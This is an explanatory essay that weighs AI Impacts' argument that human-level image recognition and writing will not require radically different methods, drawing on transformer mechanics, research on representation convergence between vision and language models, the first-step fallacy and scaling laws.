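# Whether human-level image recognition and writing could need methods too different from today's to be reached

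## The argument and what it claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems recognise images and write fluent text, and nearly all of them do so using neural networks trained on large collections of data. Researchers disagree about whether these techniques, or others that people could develop, will bring machines to human level at both tasks. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a web page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a short argument for expecting that they will. It argues that AI already does these tasks to some degree, so it would be "somewhat surprising" if doing them as well as people "required such starkly different methods as to be impossible".

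This claim is modest because it leaves open whether today's methods are enough and sets no date. It is also hard to test as it stands, because "different", "impossible" and "human level" each have more than one meaning, and evidence against the claim on one meaning can be irrelevant on another.

### Where the premise stands

AI Impacts argues in ten steps, and the sentence about images and writing belongs to the sixth. Steps one to four concern physical possibility: human brains exist, nothing suggests they are near the limit of intelligence, and machines have advantages in speed and size, so more capable minds are very likely possible. Steps five to seven concern feasibility, meaning whether people could build such a mind on purpose. Steps eight to ten concern whether anyone will build one. AI Impacts concludes that someone probably will, because superhuman AI would be worth at least as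 much as the global labour market and its developers could probably capture a good part of that value.

Something can be physically possible without being feasible, and AI Impacts illustrates this with Niagara Falls. A waterfall with its water in exactly the positions that Niagara's water took over the last ten minutes is physically possible, since Niagara has just produced one. Yet people may never manage to reproduce it deliberately. Working out where all the water was is a very hard computation, and even with a fairly detailed list of positions, small errors would soon make the copy diverge from the original. AI Impacts sees no such obstacle to building superhuman AI, and concludes that because such AI is physically possible, it is "strongly" suggested to be feasible.

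The premise about images and writing separately supports the same conclusion, but AI Impacts gives it much less weight. The argument is that present systems behave in ways qualitatively similar to human minds, "weakly suggesting" that people can also build systems that do the same things better. If the premise turned out to be false, the stronger argument for feasibility would remain.

The premise has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version, suggested by its opening line, is that "modified versions of similar processes" would produce capabilities matching human minds. The weaker version, given in the explanation that follows, is only that the necessary methods are unlikely to be so different that nobody could ever have them. If human-level writing needs an idea that no one has yet had, and someone has it in 2035, that would count against the stronger version but not the weaker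 one. Refuting the weaker version requires showing both that the necessary methods are very different and that they are unattainable. Most criticism of current AI addresses only the first point.

The argument also moves from two examples in its premise, images and writing, to a conclusion about virtually all tasks. Even complete success on those two would therefore leave room for dispute about robotics or scientific research.

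AI Impacts also keeps a copy of the page on its main site, where the heading over the first seven steps calls superhuman AI very likely "physically possible". The wiki version has "physically feasible at some point in time", which fits the conclusion of those steps better and makes clear that there is no deadline. AI Impacts uses the conclusion again in *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, where the development of superhuman AI is the first assumption in a case that such systems could cause human extinction. The group describes that case as "suggestive but not watertight".

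### What current methods are

In this field, a model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, and returns an output, such as the name of an animal or the next word. A neural network is a model made of many simple units in layers, loosely inspired by brain cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results, transforms the total and passes it on. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a unit receives 2, −1 and 3 and has the weights −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted sum is −2.0, which a function converts to a number between 0 and 1, about 0.12, for the next layer.

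The weights and some similar numbers are the model's parameters. A computer sets them through training, rather than engineers choosing them by hand. It runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the predictions are, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training a network for images typically produces early layers that detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers that combine these into patterns such as faces.

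The measure of error is the loss. For a model that predicts text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever actually came next,

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token}),$$

so that a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. A token is one unit of input or output. Google gives the example of the word "dogs", which a model may handle as two tokens, "dog" and "s". For pictures, a token can be a small patch of the image. Most leading models now use a design of network called the transformer, in which a mechanism known as attention determines how much each part of the input matters for interpreting the rest.

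Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first train it on a very large and varied body of data. They then refine it with smaller sets of examples, people's judgements of its answers, and rewards for answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics. "Current methods" means training neural networks in both of these stages.

### Different from what?

"Starkly different methods" is most naturally read as comparing today's methods for a task with those needed to reach human level at the same task. On this reading, the worry is that networks like today's will stop improving before they match people at, for instance, understanding a photograph, and that only a very different method would go further.

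How different a new method would have to be depends on what counts as a current one. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, an earlier list of published objections, counts a technique as current if it is already known and involves no "qualitatively new ideas", a phrase from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The group admits that it has not defined the boundary precisely, which makes recent changes harder to classify. According to Bengio and colleagues, since January 2025 AI has improved less through larger models alone and increasingly through the second stage of training and through extra computation when the model is used, which lets it write out intermediate steps before it answers. Someone could call this a new method, but AI Impacts already lists reinforcement learning, the technique of training by reward, among the dominant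 methods. By that standard the change only modifies known methods, and a "starkly different" method would have to depart further from them.

The premise could also mean that image recognition and writing need methods too different from each other to be combined. Machines might then match people at either task but never at both. The wording does not favour this reading, but the worry is reasonable, since seeing and writing look like very different activities.

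How much that worry matters depends on whether one system must do everything, and AI Impacts says it need not. It defines superhuman AI as "a set of AI systems" that together match people at nearly every task and do much better than people at some. An image recogniser from one company and a writing program from another could both belong to the set, even if they shared no techniques. AI Impacts also treats "human level" as the performance of the whole population, since no single person can do every job.

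The definition removes most of the worry about incompatible methods, though not all of it. A set that covers virtually all tasks must cover those that combine images and text, such as describing a photograph in words or answering a written question about a chart. So either some member of the set must handle both, or two members must be able to pass each other enough information to do the task together.

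Whether AI counts as human-level can also depend on its cost. AI Impacts equates human-level performance across virtually all tasks with "high-level machine intelligence", a term from its surveys of AI researchers. Its page on the meaning of human-level AI (AI Impacts, 2014) gives the survey definition: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A collection of specialised systems could match people at every task and still not meet this definition because it cost too much to run. The page therefore distinguishes human level at any cost from human level at human cost.

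### Impossible in what sense?

In the strictest sense, "impossible" means that the laws of physics forbid something, as they forbid a perpetual-motion machine. The standard reply to the claim that human-level performance is impossible in this sense is that human brains already achieve it.

A problem can also be intractable, meaning that it is solvable in principle but only with time or resources that grow too fast to be practical. Besides Niagara, AI Impacts mentions the hash function, a procedure that scrambles any input into a short string of characters. Computing the string takes a moment, but finding an input that yields a given string can take longer than anyone could wait, even though such an input exists and would be easy to check. If training a network to human level were like reversing a hash function, no amount of engineering would help much.

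A workable and affordable method might also exist without anyone ever finding it. Among the critics AI Impacts quotes, the roboticist Rodney Brooks comes closest to this view. In 2018 he pointed out that physicists needed 99 years to detect the gravitational waves Einstein predicted in 1916, and that controlled nuclear fusion had seemed forty years away for more than sixty years. He suspected that human-level AI is harder than either and will take "hundreds of years". But this is still a forecast of delay, and AI Impacts sets no date, so the premise would hold even if Brooks were entirely right. It fails only if nobody ever finds a method.

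Finally, two methods might be "too different" in the sense that each works alone but they can't be combined in one system without ruining one or both. This is the sense involved in the worry that image recognition and writing need incompatible methods. Evidence for it would have to come from attempts to build systems that do both.

In the premise, "impossible" most plausibly means either intractable or never found. AI Impacts has already dealt with physics in the earlier steps, and its definition refers to a set of systems, so whether they can be combined into one is secondary. Both remaining senses are hard to establish, which favours the premise. Showing intractability requires a mathematical argument about learning or computation, and a record of failed attempts can make "never found" more likely but can't prove it.

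### Which people, and which test?

"Human level" is a comparison, so it needs some people to compare with and a test for them to take. In AI research the test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

AI Impacts sets a high bar by comparing machines with the human population as a whole, which can do any task "as well as the most proficient human". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. These adults do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and access to the same tools. A system's level is the share of them it outperforms on each of ten broad abilities, such as perception, memory and reasoning. A system that scores above the median on all ten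 matches at least half the sample on each ability, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues caution that even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, compares AI with skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average, and most attended leading universities. On the two collections of longer tasks, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. A model could easily do better than the median adult at such work but worse than METR's professionals, so it could correctly be called above or below human level, depending on the comparison group.

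Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to remove the ambiguity by rating each question according to how many people in the world could answer it. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed, the difficulty level is

$$L = -\log_B p.$$

With the base *B* set at 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has level 2, and one that one person in a thousand can answer has level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers start from the results of real groups, such as schoolchildren in international assessments, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do. They leave out every question that needs a picture, so the scale does not cover images.

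Tests that combine images and language often have no human score. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 such benchmarks and found that 52 gave none. Only one of the 101 stated a time limit for the people it tested, and only one stated the screen resolution. People score differently depending on how long they can study an image and how large it is, so even when a benchmark has a human score, it is often unclear what level of human performance a machine has matched.

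Under a strict standard, a machine is at human level only if it is at least as good as people at every skill. AI Impacts points out that the first machine to meet this standard will be far better than people at many of those skills. A system can therefore be well past human level at most of what it does and still fall short of the standard because of one persistent weakness.

### How the expectation could fail

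With the terms settled, AI Impacts' expectation could still turn out wrong in any of these ways:

- Images and text might need different kinds of network, so that progress on one would say little about the other.
- Doing a task partly might be poor evidence that the same approach can do it fully, an error that critics call the first-step fallacy.
- AI might be much further from people at understanding images than its benchmark scores suggest.
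- Fluent text might likewise hide a large distance between AI and people who write well.
- Training one model on both images and text might make it worse at each.
- Some abilities that both tasks draw on, such as causal reasoning and common sense, might be beyond current methods however much data and computing power developers add.
- If separate abilities did turn out to need separate methods, engineers might be unable to join those methods in a working system.
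- The human brain might prove less than it seems to, because knowing that a thing exists is not the same as knowing how to build one.
- Someone might prove mathematically that no practical amount of data or computation is enough to reach human level.

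## How one kind of network came to handle both images and text

Until about 2020, image researchers and language researchers mostly used different tools, and each field replaced its tools separately.

### Two histories

In image recognition, engineers at first wrote formulas by hand to pick out edges, corners and textures. The formulas turned each picture into a set of numbers, and a fairly simple program learned to sort pictures into categories using those numbers. The program could not use anything in the picture that the formulas missed.

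Convolutional networks, which date from the late 1980s and became dominant in the field after 2012, learn such formulas from data. Each layer slides small grids of weights across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. The design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Researchers call such built-in assumptions an inductive bias. They let the network learn from fewer examples, because once it can detect an ear in one corner of a picture, it doesn't have to learn to detect ears in the other corners.

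Language research began with grammars, which are handwritten rules for how words combine, but ordinary text has too many exceptions to these rules. Next came statistical models, which predicted the word after "a cup of" by counting how often each word had followed those three in their data. But most sequences of more than a few words never occur in any collection of text, so the models had no counts for them. Statistical models were then replaced by recurrent networks, which take in a text one word at a time and carry forward a list of numbers that summarises everything so far.

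With that design, a computer can't process the tenth word of a text until it has finished the ninth, so it can't spread the work on one text over many processors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) set out to remove this limit in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their replacement, the transformer, computes the relations between all the words at once. They built it for translation, and on a standard English-to-German test it beat every earlier system after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

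The two fields were never entirely separate. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a survey from the same year, counts convolutional networks as well as recurrent ones among the important tools for text. Still, each field changed its main method several times in a few decades, and the new method usually looked quite different from the old one. This is awkward for the stronger version of AI Impacts' premise, that modified versions of today's methods will be enough. It fits the weaker version, that the necessary methods are within reach, since researchers did find a better one each time. (The record is biased, though: a history of methods leaves out any that nobody has found.)

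### A sentence in a transformer

A program first splits a sentence such as "The dog slept" into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each word in this example can be one token. The vocabulary for Vaswani and colleagues' English–German system had about 37,000 entries.

The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it has learned for that token. In the original transformer, the list has 512 numbers. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model also adds a vector that encodes each token's position. Without that second vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input.

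Next comes attention. From each token's vector the model computes three more, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying it with learned weights. To update one token, the model compares that token's query with the key of every token it may use, and each comparison gives a score. The scores become weights, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of the values. For all tokens together,

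$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of each key. Dividing by its square root stops long keys from producing extreme scores, which would make training very slow. The softmax function turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

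Suppose that for "slept" the scaled scores are 0 with "The", 2 with "dog" and 1 with "slept". Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. About two thirds of the new vector for "slept" comes from "dog", so the vector now carries information about who slept. The original transformer does this eight times in parallel with different learned parameters, passes each token's result through a small ordinary network, and repeats the process over six layers.

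Finally, the model turns the last token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, a mask blocks each token from using later ones, so the model can't copy the answer. One pass over a text then produces a prediction at every position.

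### A picture in the same network

None of these steps requires the vectors to come from words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google Research applied a standard transformer to pictures with "the fewest possible modifications".

The natural choice of token would be the pixel, but attention compares every token with every other. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, which makes about 2.5 billion comparisons in each layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut the picture into square patches instead. With height *H*, width *W* and patches *P* pixels wide, the number of patches is

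$$N=\frac{HW}{P^2}=\frac{224\times 224}{16^2}=196,$$

and the number of comparisons drops to 38,416.

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by learned weights to get the patch's vector, which in the smallest version also has 768 numbers. (This is a coincidence, as the larger versions use 1,024 and 1,280.) The smallest version takes its dimensions from BERT, an earlier language model, so the picture can stand beside a sentence in a text model of the same size:

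| Step | "The dog slept" | A 224 × 224 picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 words | 196 patches |
| Vectors | 3 lists of 768 numbers | 196 lists of 768 numbers |
| Attention | each word with itself and earlier words | each patch with every patch |
| Prediction | a probability for every possible next token | a probability for every category |

To classify a picture, the model adds one extra token to the patches and predicts the category from that token's final vector. It also adds position vectors, but before training these contain no information about the layout of the picture. Each row has fourteen patches, so patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. The network has to learn this from examples, while a convolutional network has that sort of information built in.

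The missing inductive bias lowered the transformers' accuracy when data were scarce. After training on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, they were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 303 million images, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet's test. A leading convolutional network trained on the same images reached 87.54% with about four times as much computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

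The margin was small, and another convolutional network scored 88.5%, so the transformer had not reached an accuracy that convolutional networks couldn't. But equal accuracy is enough to show that images and text don't need different kinds of network. A design made for translation, with almost nothing in it specific to images, matched the best specialised designs once it was trained on enough examples.

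### What stayed different

Image and language models are now more alike in how they take in data than in how they produce results. In *Vision Generalist Model*, a survey of systems that handle many visual tasks, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) credit the transformer with turning different kinds of input into one sequence of tokens. Visual tasks still need different kinds of output. Classifying a picture requires one label, locating an object requires the corners of a box, and outlining it requires a label for every pixel. Most language tasks produce text, so next-token prediction covers nearly all of them, but Wang and colleagues found no standard design for vision.

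Making pictures often relies on a different procedure, diffusion. During training, a program mixes a picture *x* with random noise *ε*,

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = a\,x + b\,\varepsilon,$$

using more noise in some examples and less in others, and the network learns to estimate the noise. The loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the noise that the program added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this over many steps. A written description, converted into vectors, steers each step. A language model usually fixes one token before it moves to the next, while diffusion revises the whole picture every time.

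The network that estimates the noise can be a transformer, which makes the contrast less sharp. Prediction in sequence can also work on pictures. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mention image GPT, a 2020 transformer trained to generate the pixels of shrunken pictures, whose internal vectors were good enough to classify ImageNet photographs with 72% accuracy. Diffusion is also a way of training neural networks on large data sets, so it counts as a current method. AI Impacts' premise is about recognising images, which doesn't require diffusion.

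### Do networks trained apart learn the same structure?

Two networks can share a design and have nothing else in common. If someone trained one transformer on chess games and another on weather records, nobody would expect progress in chess to improve the forecasts. Images and text might have more in common, since both are records of the same world.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one representation, a shared statistical model of reality. A representation here is the vector that a network assigns to an input. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who know the world only by its shadows. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog are both shadows of the same animal. A network that predicts either images or text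 well enough should end up capturing the structure of the world behind them.

Vectors from two networks can't be compared number by number, so Huh and colleagues compare neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, ran the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and found the ten nearest pictures to each picture and the ten nearest captions to each caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common,

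$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k},$$

with *n* = 1,024 and *k* = 10. If a picture of a lighthouse has ten neighbours, and two of their captions are among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, that item scores 0.2. Unrelated models would average just under 0.01.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether this means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with much left to explain.

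They also give a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealised world. The world is a series of separate events, and every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, with no loss of information in either. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity of its vectors for observations *a* and *b* becomes

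$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where the fraction says how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than chance would predict, and *c* is a constant. Pictures and sentences match the events one to one, so these frequencies are the same for both, and the two networks must learn the same similarities.

The argument's main weakness is that real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example a reviewer gave Huh and colleagues, and no caption gives every detail of a photograph. Huh and colleagues suggest that agreement may be limited by how much information the picture and the text share, and they found that more detailed captions raised the agreement score.

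### How much they share

Several groups tested the hypothesis in 2026. One worry was that large models might look alike for reasons unrelated to their data. On many measures, longer vectors produce some similarity even between unrelated models. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then counting only similarity above a level that the shuffled data almost never reached.

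Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on one global measure, which compares the similarities among all items at once. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on how far apart they are, and named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

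The calibration may be partly at fault. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that in larger models the threshold from shuffled data can rise faster than the score. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and global agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers chosen in advance instead of the best match, calibration did not reverse the trend. So the agreement about neighbours survives calibration, but whether models also converge globally is still open.

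*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that the neighbour measure ignores distances while the usual global measures depend on them. When the two kinds of measure disagree, the cause could therefore be either the scale they cover or their sensitivity to distance. The study introduced a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, the researchers found the shortest set of links joining all 1,024 items, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also survived calibration and grew with model size.

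They then also required the shared links to have similar lengths. At a setting where a 10% mismatch reduces a link's weight by about three fifths, the local score kept 39% of its value and the global score 35%. They conclude that models share relations much more than distances. The evidence on distances seems solid to the extent that it agrees with Gröger and colleagues, who used a different method. The evidence for global agreement is weaker, because any such set of links must include the one from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

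The most damaging result is that vision and language models agree much less on fine detail. When a collection is small, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near, and two models can agree because there is nothing closer to choose. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the agreement score of one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a captioned photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car at the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they are different items, so they don't count as agreement.

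Shi and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 15 million cover much shorter distances than ten out of 1,024, so part of the fall comes from a stricter test. That is true, and Koepke and colleagues themselves found that agreement was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the stricter test. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so details missing from the captions can't be the whole explanation. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, also found that agreement between vision and language models was up to twice as high on pictures that different vision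 models represent alike as on pictures that they represent differently.

Whether agreement still grows as language models improve depends on the test. Koepke and colleagues found that, across 55 language models, agreement levels off for recent ones when ability is measured by a benchmark of reasoning or knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace much of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often say little about the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement and general knowledge was 0.66 on a set with careful human descriptions, against 0.46 on the Wikipedia set. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics.

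Herbst and colleagues also partly answer the question that Huh and colleagues left open. The score rises above 0.3 with clean captions, and even two models of the same kind reach only about 0.5, so a score of 0.16 out of 1 made the agreement look weaker than it is. However, Herbst and colleagues used about 1,000 pairs per test, so their results support the trend for coarse agreement but do not address the loss of detail.

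Size may also matter less than the training task. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million parameters matched vision models more closely than a language model with 72 billion did (0.184 versus 0.154). The small model learned from text accompanying 940 million web images, so the choice of text may explain some of its lead.

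All these scores measure resemblance, which might have no effect on what the models do. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether one model can use another's vectors. For every word, they found the direction in each model's internal vectors that most increases the tendency to output that word. They then used some of the words to work out a single rotation that carries these directions from one model to another, and tested it on the words they had left out. They took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a multimodal model's internal vectors for the patches of a dog photograph. The multimodal model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant".

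That model had trained on text as well as pictures, so the stricter test used 19 image classifiers trained without any text. In these classifiers too, a rotated word direction raised the score of the matching category above almost all the others. This is good evidence that the shared structure affects the classifiers' output. But this structure is at the level of named objects, and ImageNet takes its categories from a database of English words, so language had shaped the classifiers' training labels.

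### What a shared design means for AI Impacts' argument

The objection that images and text need different kinds of network is now much weaker, because one design, the transformer, performs at or near the top in both fields. The remaining differences lie mainly in the training task and the form of the output. Sharing a design makes progress in the two fields more interdependent, but it doesn't make human-level performance more likely in either. An improvement to transformers can help with both images and text, and if transformers can't learn something that both tasks require, progress in both will stall. Success in both fields is therefore weaker evidence for current methods than two independent successes would be.

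If the Platonic hypothesis were fully true, progress in modelling text would also be progress in modelling what pictures show. Huh and colleagues infer that text should help to train vision models and pictures should help to train language models. The coarse agreement found so far supports only a modest form of this. A language model's vectors may help to tell dogs from elephants, but they are a poor guide to which of two dogs looks more like a third. Vision models agree with each other on much of that detail, which suggests that they learn it from pictures and that more text would not replace the pictures. Whether training one model on both kinds of data helps or harms it is a separate question that requires experiments on such models.

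But AI Impacts' argument doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A machine could recognise birds as well as an ornithologist even if its representations of them matched no language model's. Perfect agreement between representations also wouldn't prove that machines understand what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity can't determine what a representation is about. If a vector responds both to dogs and to foxes at dusk, it might stand for "dog", with occasional mistakes, or for "dog or fox at dusk", with none. Two networks could share that vector and have all the same vectors near it, yet both mistake the fox for a dog.

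## Whether partial success predicts full success

AI Impacts infers what AI could do as well as people from what it already does "at some level of performance". Critics of AI call this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. They object that a system can do part of a task by methods that could never do the rest.

### The first-step fallacy

The name comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who worked on machine translation in the 1950s. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), Bar-Hillel argued that going from not doing something to doing it badly is usually a much shorter step than going from doing it badly to doing it correctly. When people see a computer do something badly that they thought it couldn't do at all, they tend to assume that it only needs more time to get it right.

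Bar-Hillel used chess as his example, telling a conference in 1967 that if a computer plays the first six or seven moves well, nobody can deduce that it will play the rest of the game well. The day before, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had told the same audience that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded that he seemed to be wrong, and later went to MIT to play against the program. It made each of its standard opening moves within a second or so. On the tenth move Bar-Hillel played one that experts would not recommend, and after about a minute and a half the program made a blunder that clearly lost it the game. Chess programs often take their opening moves from a stored list of expert play, so good openings are weak evidence that a program can find good moves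 on its own.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term and gave it its best-known illustration. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he objected to two researchers who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. The climber does get nearer, but nobody will reach the moon by climbing better. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the same complaint about more recent claims, such as a description of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence".

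The image is an odd way to show that a goal is out of reach, because people had landed on the moon by 1972, as Dreyfus mentions in the same chapter. They got there with rockets, so the comparison counts against the stronger version of AI Impacts' premise, that modified versions of today's methods will be enough, but not against the weaker one.

Treating partial success as a guarantee of full success is a fallacy. AI Impacts doesn't commit it, because it treats partial success only as weak evidence. An observation can be evidence for a conclusion without proving it, as long as the observation is more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

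### How much evidence is it?

An example with invented numbers makes this exact. Before seeing any results, someone gives a 50% chance that current methods are enough for human level at some task, 40% that the task needs new methods that people can find, and 10% that the necessary methods are unreachable. Partial success has a probability of 0.9 in the first case, 0.6 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Then AI does partly succeed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the new probability of each hypothesis *H* after the success *S*:

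$$P(H\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid H)\,P(H)}{(0.9\times 0.5)+(0.6\times 0.4)+(0.3\times 0.1)}=\frac{P(S\mid H)\,P(H)}{0.72}.$$

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with probabilities of success that are closer together, at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Hypothesis | Before | After (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | After (0.9, 0.85, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | 50% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| New but reachable methods | 40% | 33.3% | 39.1% |
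| Unreachable methods | 10% | 4.2% | 9.2% |

With the original numbers, the chance that human level is reachable at all rises from 90% to 95.8%, so most of that confidence was there from the start. Someone who began at 50% for "unreachable", and split the rest evenly, would still put "unreachable" at about 29% after the same success. People with different starting estimates can therefore still disagree after partial success, even though it makes both of them more confident that human level is reachable.

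With the closer numbers, almost nothing changes, and if all three were equal, nothing would. So the dispute is about how much more likely partial success is when full success is within reach than when it isn't. In Bar-Hillel's chess game it was hardly more likely, because a program could play a good opening whether or not it could play chess.

Bar-Hillel also had a general reason to expect such cases, which is that researchers solve the easy problems first. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he considered a Russian sentence of twenty words with two possible English renderings per word on average, which makes a few tens of thousands of combinations. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four. That leaves 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so it has removed more than 99% of them, and many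 people would conclude that the job was nearly done. But the four remaining words are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", in which the last 20% of a task takes many times the effort of the first 80%. (Part of the illusion comes from counting combinations. On a logarithmic scale, like the one used for loss, about two fifths of the uncertainty is still there.)

### Scaling laws

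Supporters of current methods can cite curves showing how performance changes as developers add resources, which is more evidence than a single partial success. For one measure, the loss, these curves are very regular.

A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted

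$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The middle term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as *N* grows. The last term is the extra loss from limited data, and it shrinks as *D* grows. The researchers estimated the constants *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* from their results, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly the two terms shrink.

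Hoffmann and colleagues put *E* at 1.69, *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28. For their largest model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.08 comes from limited size and 0.16 from limited data. To halve the size term, *N*<sup>0.34</sup> has to double, so the number of parameters must grow by a factor of

$$2^{1/0.34}\approx 7.7.$$

Halving the data term takes about 11.9 times as many tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both terms takes about 91 times as much computation. This lowers the total loss by only about 6%.

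Dreyfus offered two explanations for the diminishing returns he saw in the AI of the 1960s. Progress might be continuous, like increasing velocity, where each gain takes more energy as one approaches the speed of light. Or researchers might face a discontinuity that required "entirely different techniques". A scaling law describes the first case. Where it holds, adding resources keeps lowering the loss, but each equal reduction takes far more resources than the last.

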